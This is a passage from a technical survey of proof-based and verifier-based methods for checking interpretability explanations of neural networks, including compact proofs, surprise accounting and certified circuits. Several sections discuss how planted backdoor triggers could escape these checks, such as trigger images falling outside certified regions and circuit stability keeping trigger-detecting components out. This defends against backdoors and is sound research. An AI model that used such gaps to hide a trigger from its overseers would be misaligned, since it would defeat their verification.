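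A program can return 0 as a valid lower bound on accuracy without computing anything, or it can run the network on every input to get the exact accuracy, which may take far too long. An explanation helps to find a program between these extremes by indicating which parts of the network don't need to be computed exactly. For each such part, the program assumes the values that would lower the accuracy most. Gross and colleagues call this "pessimal ablation". It resembles patching, but uses the worst possible values instead of zeros or averages. A wrong explanation therefore makes the bound loose but cannot make it false.

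In the following example, a bound on the network's accuracy also limits the explanation's error, though such a bound usually doesn't. The explanation is effectively "the network returns the largest number", which is always the right answer. The network agrees with the explanation whenever the network is correct, so a proof that it is correct on at least 95% of inputs also proves that the two disagree on at most 5%. This limits the average error, even though the calculation uses the worst case for everything it omits.

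### A transformer that finds the largest number

The task, Max-of-K, is to read $K$ whole numbers and return the largest. In the main experiment, $K$ is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63, which gives 16.8 million possible inputs. Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5% of these inputs. The transformers' average accuracy over all inputs was 99.92%. Each transformer has one attention head and no MLP, and outputs its answer at the last position.

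Leaving aside small terms that depend on position, the network's score for a candidate answer $c$ is

$$D(x_4,c) + \frac{\sum_i e^{s(x_4,x_i)}\,V(x_i,c)}{\sum_i e^{s(x_4,x_i)}} .$$

Here $s$ determines how much attention the last position pays to the number $x_i$, $V$ is what attending to $x_i$ adds to the score of $c$, and $D$ is the direct contribution of the last number. Each is a 64 × 64 table computed from the weights.

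The head attends to the largest number and copies it. The attention table $s$ depends almost entirely on $x_i$. Its entries rise by about 1.24 when $x_i$ increases by 1, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. The table is close to rank one, with a largest singular value about 620 times the second. In the output table $V$, each number above about 6 adds most to its own score, and only about 0.01% of inputs contain no number above 6. The direct contribution $D$ is small.

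### From a brute-force proof to a low-rank one

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs, which takes about 140 trillion operations.

The cubic proof uses only the fact that the network consists of these three tables. It tests inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. To see why that is enough, let $m$ be the correct answer and $c$ a wrong one, and write $\Delta V$ and $\Delta D$ for the contributions to $c$ minus the contributions to $m$. Multiplying through by the denominator, which is positive, shows that $m$ beats $c$ exactly when

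$$\sum_i e^{s(x_4,x_i)}\big(\Delta V(x_i)+\Delta D(x_4)\big) < 0 .$$

Each position now contributes a separate term to the sum. With the largest number and the last number held fixed, one of the numbers in the remaining positions has the largest term, and filling all those positions with it cannot decrease the sum. If the network is right on every input simplified this way, it is also right on the original input.

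The program tests roughly $64^3$ combinations, assumes the worst order of the numbers, and counts every input made up of numbers that passed. It takes about 34 million operations and proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. That leaves about 790,000 inputs unproved, although the networks are wrong on only about 13,000. Any rare trigger would have to be among the unproved inputs.

To avoid the cubic amount of computation, the next proof stops testing the third number individually. It groups together all numbers that are at least some gap below the largest, then assumes that the group draws as much attention, and lowers the score as much, as any member could. These two worst cases may belong to different numbers, in which case no real input produces the combination. An input with another number inside the gap counts as a failure. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely,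 the gaps were typically 1 to 5 and excluded about 6.9% of inputs. The proof's length includes the work of checking the gaps but not the search for good ones, which can take longer than the brute-force proof.

The low-rank proof also uses the explanation of attention. It replaces the attention table with its main rank-one component and bounds the remainder. This reduces the attention part of the computation from $v^2d$ to $vd^2$, where $v = 64$ is the vocabulary size and $d = 32$ is the stream width. Another version reduces it further, to $vd$.

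| Proof | How the cost grows | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $v^{K+1}Kd$ | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | $v^3K^2$ | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | $v^2K^2 + v^2d$ | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Low-rank attention | $v^2K^2 + vd^2 + v^2d$ | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Cheapest attention | $v^2K^2 + vd + v^2d$ | 2 million | 31.6% |

The term $v^2d$ remains in the last two rows because Gross and colleagues found no efficient way to bound the output table. For a network this small, the low-rank proof takes slightly more operations than the sub-cubic one. It would take fewer only with a larger vocabulary.

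The computation saved over brute force grows quickly with $K$. For $K = 20$, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, roughly $2^{70}$ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof took under two minutes and proved an average accuracy of 88.4%.

All these proofs are incomplete because the theorems are about exact real numbers, whereas the programs use rounded arithmetic. A complete proof would need to subtract an allowance for rounding, which Gross and colleagues leave to future work.

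### What length and tightness reveal about an explanation

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on their networks: brute force, the cubic proof, and 100 sub-cubic variants. Each variant combines one of ten ways of bounding the attention leftovers with one of five ways of bounding the direct path, with or without one further trick. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds.

The extra trick deals with quantities that cancel. Suppose a score is the sum of $k(y)$ and $-k(y)$, where $k$ ranges from 0 to 10. The sum is always 0, but minimising each term separately gives $0 - 10 = -10$. Moving the shared part from one term to the other before minimising gives the true minimum of 0. Without this trick, the sub-cubic proof's bound falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

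That fall matters when we use compact proofs to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents them as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any causal explanation of a network. But the trick doubles the bound without changing the network or the explanation. A poor bound may therefore only mean that nobody has found the right proof technique, though a good one is still strong evidence for an explanation.

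Comparisons within one type of proof are more informative. Among proofs that treat the attention table as rank one, the bound was higher for networks whose table was closer to rank one. For the type with the clearest trend, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound. Across types, the relationship reverses, because proofs that use more of the explanation also discard more of the network. Gross and colleagues therefore judge an explanation by how much it tightens the bound for a given proof length.

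### Errors with no known structure

The low-rank proof must bound the attention that its main component does not explain. This leftover is a product of four matrices that look like random noise. For the network they studied most closely, Gross and colleagues used several methods to calculate the largest amount by which the leftover could favour one number over another. A step from one number to the next changes the attention score by about 7 before the usual division by $\sqrt d$, so dividing each result by 7 gives the number of steps the leftover could cancel.

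| Treatment of the four matrices | Largest difference | In steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply them and read off the result | 1.85 (exact) | 0.3 |
| Multiply them into two, then combine worst cases row by row | 7.94 | 1.1 |
| Multiply them, then use the largest singular value | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Multiply their separate largest singular values | 43 | 6 |
| Combine worst cases row by row, without multiplying | 97 | 14 |
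| Multiply their Frobenius norms | 2,732 | 390 |

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It is the quickest of these to compute, but the resulting bound allows noise to cancel a difference of up to 390 steps. The numbers are at most 63 steps apart, so this bound is too loose to prove that the network prefers 63 to 0.

Each matrix is small, and so is their true product. The bounds grow because, when they are calculated only from the matrices' sizes, they have to allow for the largest effects lining up. Multiplying the matrices would show that these effects don't line up, but the proof was meant to avoid that calculation. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why noise doesn't build up.

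### Proofs for networks with an MLP

Two follow-up studies apply the method to networks with nonlinear layers. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained networks with one hidden layer to combine two elements of a group. Their main example is $S_5$, the group of all 120 reorderings of five objects. Given reorderings $x$ and $y$, the network has to identify the single reordering $x\star y$ that has the same effect as performing both.

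They found that the score for an answer $z$ depends approximately only on $x^{-1}\star z\star y^{-1}$. For the right answer, this expression is always the reordering that leaves everything in place. In an idealised network that follows the rule exactly, the right answer therefore has the same lead over the others for all 14,400 pairs, so a program has to calculate the lead only once. The proof then works as follows:

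1. Build the idealised network from the explanation and the trained weights.
2. Calculate the lead of the right answer in the idealised network.
3. For each pair, bound how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is too large for that difference to overturn.

Step 3 bounds the error between the original model and a simplified one. The whole calculation ran three times faster than brute force and proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the $S_5$ networks. This threefold saving is small compared with the four-million-fold saving of the cubic Max-of-K proof. But Wu and colleagues could get no useful bound from two earlier explanations of the same kind of network, which had contradicted each other. The proof therefore gave them a reason other than intuition to prefer the new explanation.

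Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied transformers that add two numbers and return the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers knew what went into the MLP and what came out, but had described its behaviour only by running it on every input. Yip and colleagues explain the MLP as a way of calculating an integral. Each neuron supplies the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and the total approximates

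$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\Big[\cos\big(\tfrac k2(a+b)+\phi\big)\Big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big) ,$$

where ReLU replaces negative values by zero and $k$ is one of a few multiples of $2\pi/59$. The result is largest when $c$ is the correct answer.

The error is then the difference between the area under a smooth curve and the total area of the rectangles that approximate it. Yip and colleagues set aside a linear part, which they can compute exactly, and show that the slope of the remaining curve is at most 2. If the rectangles all had width $w$, the total error would be at most $\pi w$. The neurons for one frequency are 0.054 apart on average, so even spacing would give a limit of about 0.17. The integral averages about 0.42 in size, so the limit on the relative error would be 40%. The actual spacing is uneven, so the limit for a trained network is different.

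Calculating the bound takes one pass over the neurons and the 59 possible outputs, whereas brute force runs all the neurons on 3,481 input pairs. Yip and colleagues regard a bound as meaningful if the relative error is below 100%. This is a low standard, since an MLP that always output zero would have an error of exactly 100%. The bound also applies to the MLP's output, not directly to the network's final answer.

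### How an error grows from layer to layer

All these networks are shallow. In a deep network, an error in one layer changes the input to the next. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) derives the resulting bound. Let $a_\ell$ be the activation after layer $\ell$, $\hat a_\ell$ the explanation's approximation of it, and $f_\ell$ the function that the layer computes. Adding and subtracting $f_\ell(\hat a_{\ell-1})$ gives

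$$\|a_\ell-\hat a_\ell\| \le \|f_\ell(a_{\ell-1})-f_\ell(\hat a_{\ell-1})\| + \|f_\ell(\hat a_{\ell-1})-\hat a_\ell\| .$$

The first term is the old error after passing through the layer. If the layer can enlarge the distance between two activations by at most a factor $K_\ell$, its gain, this term is at most $K_\ell$ times the old error. The second term is the new error that the explanation makes in this layer. Writing $\varepsilon_\ell$ for the bound on the total error and $\eta_\ell$ for a bound on the new error,

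$$\varepsilon_\ell = K_\ell\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1} + \eta_\ell .$$

If the error starts at zero and every layer has gain $K$ and new error $\eta$, then after $L$ layers

$$\varepsilon_L = \eta\,(1+K+\dots+K^{L-1}) = \eta\,\frac{K^L-1}{K-1} .$$

For a 12-layer network where each layer has gain 2 and adds new error of at most 0.01, the bound is $0.01\times4095$, or about 41. With gain 1, it would be 0.12.

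The real error may be anywhere up to this bound. Suppose each layer doubles errors in one direction out of 768 and leaves the other directions unchanged, so its gain is 2. If all 12 layers double the same direction and every new error points that way, the final error is 41. If each layer doubles a different, randomly chosen direction and the new errors also point in random directions, the doubling has little effect and the final error is about $0.01\times\sqrt{12}$, or 0.035. The recursion uses only the gains, which are the same in both cases, so its bound has to cover the worse one.

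Improving the explanation can only partly offset this growth. Halving the new error in every layer halves the bound, but with a gain of 2, adding one more layer roughly doubles the bound again.

### Attempts on language models

Gross and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* proposes a method that could work for any model. It uses a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but reconstructs the activations of many layers from a single list of features. The recursion above bounds the distance between the model's final activation and the crosscoder's reconstruction of it.

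Much of the new error in an MLP comes from features that act on the same neuron, since the neuron's response to their sum differs from the sum of its responses to each. The simplest version of the recipe keeps the feature with the largest effect on each neuron and treats the others as error. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes short stories, the largest feature supplied an average of 30% of the total effect. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on the other features raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, or to 80% with a 20% increase.

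For a single MLP layer the recipe gives a meaningful bound, but for the whole model the errors are still too large.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose another way to connect the layers. They use a network verifier to bound the difference between one layer and its sparse replacement for every activation in a small region. They obtained bounds for layers of GPT-2 and several newer open models, including Llama 3.2 1B. For the sparse autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, the largest error in any entry of the stream was typically below 1. Both the proved bounds and the errors found by searching for bad inputs rose in later layers, so the explanations themselves were getting worse. Retraining the autoencoder at layer 6 with the verifier's bound in its objective reduced the proved bound by about 90%.

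To get a guarantee for the whole model, Ladner and Althoff would have to show that everything leaving one layer's region lands inside the next layer's region. This avoids multiplying gains, but the regions are not yet large enough. At layer 6 of GPT-2, for instance, the region is about five times too small. They built each region around activations from sampled paraphrases of a sentence, so until the regions connect, each bound applies only to one layer and its region, not to all the activations that the original set of sentences could produce.

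### Whether proof is too strict a standard

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the Max-of-K project but does not expect proofs to work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including ways unrelated to the behaviour in question. Proving that none of these interactions matters means proving an absence of structure, which is hard even in pure mathematics. For example, nobody has proved that one tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although almost everyone expects it.

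ARC suggests making the best estimate on the assumption that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. For π, that means treating the digits as random, which gives an estimate of one tenth. ARC calls such an argument a heuristic explanation. Unlike a proof, it is open to revision if someone finds more structure. For the Max-of-K networks, a heuristic explanation similar to the cubic proof gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds.

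Without a proof, one needs another way to judge an explanation. ARC proposes *surprise accounting*, which adds two quantities measured in bits:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise that remains given the explanation}.$$

The first quantity counts how many things in the explanation just happened to work out, and it corresponds to proof length. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still seems to someone who knows the explanation, and it corresponds to tightness. A lower total indicates a better explanation.

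ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations, although it looks random. Without an explanation, each TRUE has probability one half, so encoding it takes one bit.

| What the explanation points out | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
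| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so noticing that the last gate is an OR reduces the surprise of each TRUE output to $\log_2(4/3)$, or 0.415 bits. Including the pattern of NOT gates adds 15 bits of surprise and removes just over 15, so by itself the pattern explains almost nothing. Together with the last pattern, it shows that one half of the circuit always outputs the opposite of the other. For any input, one of the halves is therefore TRUE, which makes the final OR TRUE. Only the full explanation is a proof, but surprise accounting can compare the earlier ones too.

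The method accounts for rare exceptions. If an explanation gave TRUE a probability of 1 and the circuit returned FALSE even once, the remaining surprise would be infinite. But to calculate the remaining surprise exactly, we need to know the output for every input. For a large network, we would have to estimate the surprise from a sample, which could miss the exception.

The leftover attention matrices show how the assumption of no further structure can fail. Gross and colleagues replaced the matrices' entries with random values from the same distribution and recalculated the largest difference, which averaged 1.31 with a standard deviation of 0.13. The true value was 1.85, about four standard deviations higher, so an estimate that treated the matrices as pure noise would have been too low. Gross and colleagues suspect that training allows more noise for large numbers, because when the largest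 number in an input is large, it is usually further ahead of the rest. ARC could revise its estimate to account for this pattern, but only after someone had noticed it.

A planted trigger is a harder case because whoever planted it wants it hidden. ARC expects it would have to build its explanations during the model's training, partly to account for such backdoors. A proof does not need this access to training. If an input activates a trigger that makes the network answer wrongly, no valid proof can count its answer to that input as correct, even if nobody suspects a trigger.

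Proof is also worth keeping because AI systems may eventually produce the explanations. Gross argues in *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability* that people would need formal proof to trust an automated system that explains networks. A person or a simple program can check a proof without trusting the system that wrote it, whereas accepting a heuristic explanation requires trusting that the search for hidden structure was thorough. Gross nevertheless names unstructured noise as the remaining bottleneck, and in the Max-of-K paper he and his colleagues suggest replacing some worst-case assumptions with typical-case estimates. An analyst who does this should report the result as an estimate, because even one unproved step means the final number is no longer an error bound.

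## Certifying a circuit with a network verifier

Hadad and colleagues use a network verifier to decide which components a circuit can leave out. This avoids having to write a new mathematical argument for each kind of network, as compact proofs require, but the verifier may run out of time before it proves or refutes a claim. The verifier's proofs bound the difference between a circuit and its network near chosen inputs, whereas a compact proof bounds how often a network is wrong on a whole task.

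### Stacking the circuit beside the network

Input-robustness requires the circuit's output to stay within a tolerance $\delta$ of the network's throughout a region $Z$. This involves two networks, but a verifier normally examines one. Hadad and colleagues therefore build a single larger network:

1. They copy the network and, in the copy, set every component outside the circuit to zero.
2. They connect the original and the copy to the same input. For a classifier with ten classes, the stacked network has twenty outputs.
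3. They ask the verifier whether any input in $Z$ makes the two scores for the correct class differ by more than $\delta$.

Sharing the input makes the bound tighter. Suppose the network's score ranges from 3 to 9 over the region and the circuit's score is always 0.5 lower. Bounding the two separately gives ranges of 3 to 9 and 2.5 to 8.5, which allow a difference of up to 6.5. In the stacked network, the verifier can account for the two scores rising and falling together.

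The verifier, α,β-CROWN, encloses each nonlinear function between straight lines and carries the resulting bounds through the layers. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases, such as one where a particular neuron is active and one where it is not, and bounds each case. The number of cases can double with every neuron it splits, so each query has a 45-second limit.

The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and works back from the outputs, testing each component once. It removes a component only if the verifier proves that the claim still holds without it, so the claim is proven for the circuit that remains.

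### Certified circuits for small image networks

Hadad and colleagues tested four networks. The components are neurons in the MNIST network and filters in the others. A filter is a small pattern detector that the network slides across the image. They compared the verified search with an otherwise identical search that checks the tolerance only on the chosen images.

| | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | Traffic signs | Runway images |
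|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components in the network | 34 | 72 | 48 | 8 |
| Largest change to each pixel | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Tolerance $\delta$ | 2.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0.92 |
| Sampling: average circuit size | 12.6 | 16.5 | 28.9 | 5.8 |
| Sampling: circuits that hold over the region | 19.2% | 46.5% | 27.6% | 9.5% |
| Sampling: average time | 0.31 s | 0.23 s | 0.11 s | 0.01 s |
| Verified: average circuit size | 15.8 | 19.2 | 29.6 | 6.8 |
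| Verified: average time | 612 s | 2,971 s | 991 s | 180 s |

The verified circuits all hold over their regions and need only 0.7 to 3.3 more components on average, but finding them takes thousands of times longer. Each circuit also covers only three images, which in the classification tasks all come from one class. The result for MNIST is therefore a hundred separate circuits rather than a single one that explains how the network classifies digits.

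The claim limits only the score of the correct class, so with a tolerance of 2.0, a circuit could pass and still choose a different digit from the network. On MNIST, Hadad and colleagues also tried stricter measures. When all ten scores had to stay within 4.0 of the network's, the verified circuits kept 28.1 of the 34 neurons, and only 6% of the sampled circuits met the requirement.

Verified circuits are larger when the input region is larger. Allowing each MNIST pixel to change by 0.05 instead of 0.01 raised their average size from 15.8 to 28.8 neurons, and none of the sampled circuits held over the larger region. The averages don't show whether more neurons matter over that region or the verifier couldn't prove within 45 seconds that the extra neurons don't matter.

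Even the largest of these regions is small compared with a typical trigger. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a white square in the corner of a digit image changes several black pixels by 1, which is twenty times the largest change allowed. The triggered image lies outside the region, so a circuit can omit every neuron that detects the square and still be certified.

### Proving a match for a range of patch values

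These proofs fix everything outside the circuit at zero, and another choice of patch values might change the result. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows how much such choices matter for the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 Small. The original test of that circuit replaced the other components with their average activations, and the circuit reportedly recovered 87% of the network's logit difference. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with several reasonable variations. Patching individual connections instead of whole components gave scores well above 100%. Some other combinations gave scores below 0%, which means that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one.

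A tiny transformer built from a known program shows how two patching methods can disagree. The program calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection in the transformer supplies only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every text. Replacing its value with the one from another text therefore changes nothing and makes the connection seem unnecessary, but it seems essential when the value is set to zero, because that destroys the position information. Miller and colleagues conclude that the patching method partly determines which task the circuit has to perform.

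Hadad and colleagues respond with a second guarantee, which covers a whole set of patch values. For a fixed input $x$, a circuit $C$ is "patching-robust" if

$$\forall \alpha \in \mathcal H_{\overline C}(Z):\quad \| f_C(x \mid \overline C = \alpha) - f_G(x)\|_p \le \delta ,$$

where $\mathcal H_{\overline C}(Z)$ contains every combination of values that the components outside the circuit take as the network's input ranges over $Z$. To check this, the researchers again stack two copies, but with separate inputs. One copy runs the full network on an input that varies over $Z$. The other runs the circuit on $x$, and receives the activations of all the remaining components from the first copy.

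Circuits found by patching with zeros met this guarantee in 38% to 58% of cases, depending on the dataset, and those found by patching with averages met it in 33% to 63%. These figures exclude checks that ran out of time, which made up 31% of the checks on CIFAR-10. Searching with the verifier produced circuits of similar size that always met the guarantee. For CIFAR-10, where the tolerance was only 0.1, these circuits kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters and took 90 minutes each to find.

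This answers the criticism only for patch values in the set, which is narrow in these experiments. The region $Z$ is a small neighbourhood of $x$, so the patched components receive almost the values they would have had anyway. If the neighbourhood shrank to the single point $x$, they would receive exactly those values, and a circuit with no components would match the network. Verified circuits on MNIST were larger when the neighbourhood was larger, averaging 11.3 neurons when pixels could change by 0.005, 17.0 at 0.01 and 23.2 at 0.05. In one test that combined both guarantees, the search returned an empty circuit, which the researchers excluded.

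A small patching-robust circuit may therefore rely on the rest of the network for most of the answer. A stronger test would use a region $Z$ that includes images of other digits. The definition allows this, but the verifier would have to cover a far larger region.

### Four meanings of "smallest circuit"

The toy network described earlier, which combines six components by exclusive or (⊕), separates four notions of minimal size. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0 or 1, and its components are

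$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = x_2\oplus x_2 = 0 .$$

A circuit counts as faithful if, like the full network, it returns $x_2$ for all four possible inputs.

| Notion | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks it | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
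| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit in the network has fewer components | $v_1$ |

The full network is only quasi-minimal, because removing $v_1$ breaks it but removing $v_6$ does not. The circuit made up of $v_1$ to $v_5$ is also locally minimal, because removing any one of the five changes the output, although Hadad and colleagues use it as their example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal. The pair $v_2, v_4$ returns $x_1\oplus x_1\oplus x_2 = x_2$, which neither component can do alone, but the pair is twice as large as the circuit that contains only $v_1$.

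Stronger notions of minimality require more checks. A binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit among 34 neurons in about six checks. Testing each neuron once takes 34. Guaranteeing local minimality requires repeating that pass over the remaining neurons until none can be removed, which could take up to 595 checks.

A single pass is enough for subset-minimality if faithfulness is *monotonic*, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Faithfulness is not monotonic in the toy network, since $v_1$ alone is faithful but $v_1$ and $v_2$ together return $x_1\oplus x_2$. Hadad and colleagues prove that their two guarantees combined are monotonic if the region that supplies the patch values contains the input region, and if any mixture of activations from different inputs in the patching region also arises from a single input in that region.

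The second condition fails for an ordinary layered network, including the MNIST one, unless its later layers stay constant over the whole region. The first layer determines the second, so no single image can produce the first layer's activations from one image and the second layer's from another, unless both images give the same second-layer activations. One repair would be to let each patched component vary independently, over an interval that contains every value it could take when the earlier components also vary independently over their own intervals. Faithfulness would then be monotonic, but the verifier would have to cover combinations that no image produces, and the circuits would probably grow.

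Monotonicity also makes it possible to prove a lower limit on circuit size. If removing a group of components from the full network breaks the match, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of that group. No faithful circuit can therefore be smaller than the smallest set with a member from every such group. On MNIST, Hadad and colleagues tested all groups of up to three neurons, which took thousands of queries per image. Some of the circuits from the single-pass search were as small as the resulting limit, but the limit is proven only where faithfulness is monotonic.

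### Why faster verifiers would not be enough

Part of the difficulty is in searching for a circuit, not in the verifier. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses dozens of such search problems for multilayer perceptrons. One is to decide whether a network contains a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the network on one given input, which is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit only requires running it and the network once, but unless P = NP, no algorithm can find one in polynomial time in every case.

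If the circuit has to match the network on all inputs, the problem is complete for the class $\Sigma_2^p$, which computer scientists believe to be harder still. Even checking a proposed circuit then means ruling out a mismatch on any of exponentially many inputs. The verified circuits fall between these cases because they have to match the network on a region of inputs. For networks with ReLU neurons, checking one such circuit is already NP-hard.

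Finding the smallest circuit remains hard even in shallow networks, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. Adolfi and colleagues found that quasi-minimal circuits for a single input are easy to compute, though these can contain many neurons that don't contribute to the behaviour. They suggest that popular circuit-finding methods succeed mainly at this easier problem.

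These are worst-case results, and trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far is against this. Their results also apply to searches for circuits made up of individual neurons in a transformer's MLPs.

### A language-model circuit built for verification

In August 2026, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* still described both verified circuits and compact proofs as limited to small models. The nearest thing to a verified circuit in a language model is in Somani's *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026). The model is as large as GPT-2 Small, but Somani changed it to make verification possible. Its attention and MLP layers use piecewise-linear functions. After training, Somani removed the rescaling steps, with little effect on how well the model predicts text, and then replaced attention heads in the circuit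 with short programs that select tokens by identity and position.

The circuit selects a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation. It has three connections, which lead from the input tokens through the first MLP and one program to the output. A solver proved in 67 seconds that the circuit selects the correct mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. For each connection, the solver also found 640 prompts on which removing that connection changes the selected mark.

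Running the circuit on 1,280 prompts would have been enough to check its choices. The solver's more useful result covers infinitely many cases. Let $m$ be the lead of the chosen mark over the other, and let $u_y$ and $u_t$ be the vectors that turn the final residual stream into their two scores. Changing every entry of the stream by at most $\epsilon$ can reduce the lead by at most $\epsilon\|u_y-u_t\|_1$, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of the entries. The choice is therefore safe whenever

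$$\epsilon < \frac{m}{\|u_y-u_t\|_1} .$$

The smallest value of the right-hand side over all the prompts was 0.01515. The proof covers disturbances to the stream just before the output, not changes to the prompt.

The proof compares the circuit with a written rule, not with the original language model, so it gives no limit on how much an explanation of that model leaves out. In small models, Somani found that unrestricted retraining after the changes restored performance by routing information around the new programs. In the large model, Somani therefore retrained only the weights attached to the programs. The approach worked less well on a very similar task, choosing between square and curly closing brackets, where the circuit was exact only if it kept all 144 attention heads.

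### Proving that the choice of circuit is stable

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for the unmodified GPT-2 Small and for large image classifiers. This is possible because the guarantee is about which components a circuit-finding method selects when someone edits its calibration data. It doesn't compare the circuit's outputs with the network's.

The technique, randomized smoothing, deletes each calibration example with probability $p$, runs the circuit-finding method on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the certified circuit if, with 99.9% confidence, its probability of selection exceeds a threshold $\tau$. This leaves out components that the method selects inconsistently.

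Now suppose someone adds, removes or replaces $r$ examples. With probability $p^r$, the random deletion removes all the examples that differ, and the edit has no effect. The edit can therefore change a component's probability of selection by at most $1-p^r$. A component that started above $\tau$ keeps a majority if $\tau-(1-p^r)\ge\tfrac12$, which gives

$$r \le \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} .$$

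For the image classifiers, $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$ allow one edit to a set of 50 images. For GPT-2 Small, $p = 0.99$ and $\tau = 0.95$ allow 59 edits to a set of 100 prompts. The second figure should be read with caution, because deleting each of the 100 prompts with probability 0.99 leaves no prompts in about 37% of runs. A component can then be selected in more than 95% of runs only if the method selects it when the dataset is empty. If the procedure skips empty datasets, the formula for $r$ no longer applies.

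Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit stays the same after $r$ edits, but their proof shows only that its components keep a majority. For example, a method might select a component unless the data contain one particular photograph. Without the photograph, the component appears in every run. If the photograph is swapped in, the component appears only in the 60% of runs that delete the photograph. That is still a majority, but it is below the 95% threshold, so the procedure would drop the component from the circuit.

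A stable circuit can also be unfaithful. Anani and colleagues found circuits for 100 classes of photograph in the image classifier ResNet-101 and tested them on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because standard classifiers get them wrong. The full network classified 7% of the photographs correctly, and the certified circuits classified 94% correctly. The circuits' output therefore differed from the network's on at least 87% of the photographs. They tested each circuit only on photographs of its own class, so a circuit that output that class for every picture would score 100%.

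Stability can even make a trigger harder to find. Suppose an analyst suspects a trigger and adds one photograph containing it to the 50 calibration images. If the procedure had already certified that the components that detect the trigger do not belong in the circuit, the guarantee covers this one edit, so adding the photograph will not bring them in.

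## Testing low-rank summaries beyond the data they were fitted to

Anani and colleagues' guarantee covers a few edits to the calibration data. In use, a model also receives inputs unlike anything in that data. Low-rank summaries are especially vulnerable to such inputs, because the calibration data usually determines which directions they keep.

Three claims about low-rank summaries are easy to confuse. The first is that directions with little variance affect what a network does. The second is that a summary can match the network on familiar inputs but fail on new ones. The third, and most worrying, is that a summary leaves out rare, dangerous behaviour. Experiments on small networks directly support the first two claims, but the evidence for the third is indirect.

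### Bracket matching and unfamiliar programming languages

Friedman and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer to match brackets. The training set had 200,000 sentences with 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. The researchers tested the models on closing brackets that come at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket. To predict one of these, the second layer's head has to find the most recent unclosed bracket.

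The researchers fitted the projection of this head's keys and queries to training sentences. They then compared the simplified network with the original on three kinds of test sentence:

- **Familiar structures.** The sentences repeat patterns of opening and closing brackets from training, with different bracket types. Four dimensions were enough for nearly 100% of the predictions to match.
- **New structures.** The original network was still almost always right, but the simplified network's predictions differed from it considerably.
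- **Deeper nesting.** The original was right about 75% of the time. A version with eight dimensions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original still succeeded.

The directions with the most variance seem to record coarse information about nesting depth, such as whether it is odd or even. That is usually enough to find the right bracket in a familiar sentence, but new structures require more exact information, which the projection removes.

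This summary made the network look less capable than it is, while another simplification made it look slightly more capable. Friedman and colleagues made the second head give all its attention to the highest-scoring position, a rule that needs no calibration data. The result matched the original well on familiar and new structures but not on deeper nesting, so a simplification can pass one test on new data and fail another. On deeper nesting it was slightly more accurate than the original, so an analyst using it as an explanation would miss some of the network's real mistakes.

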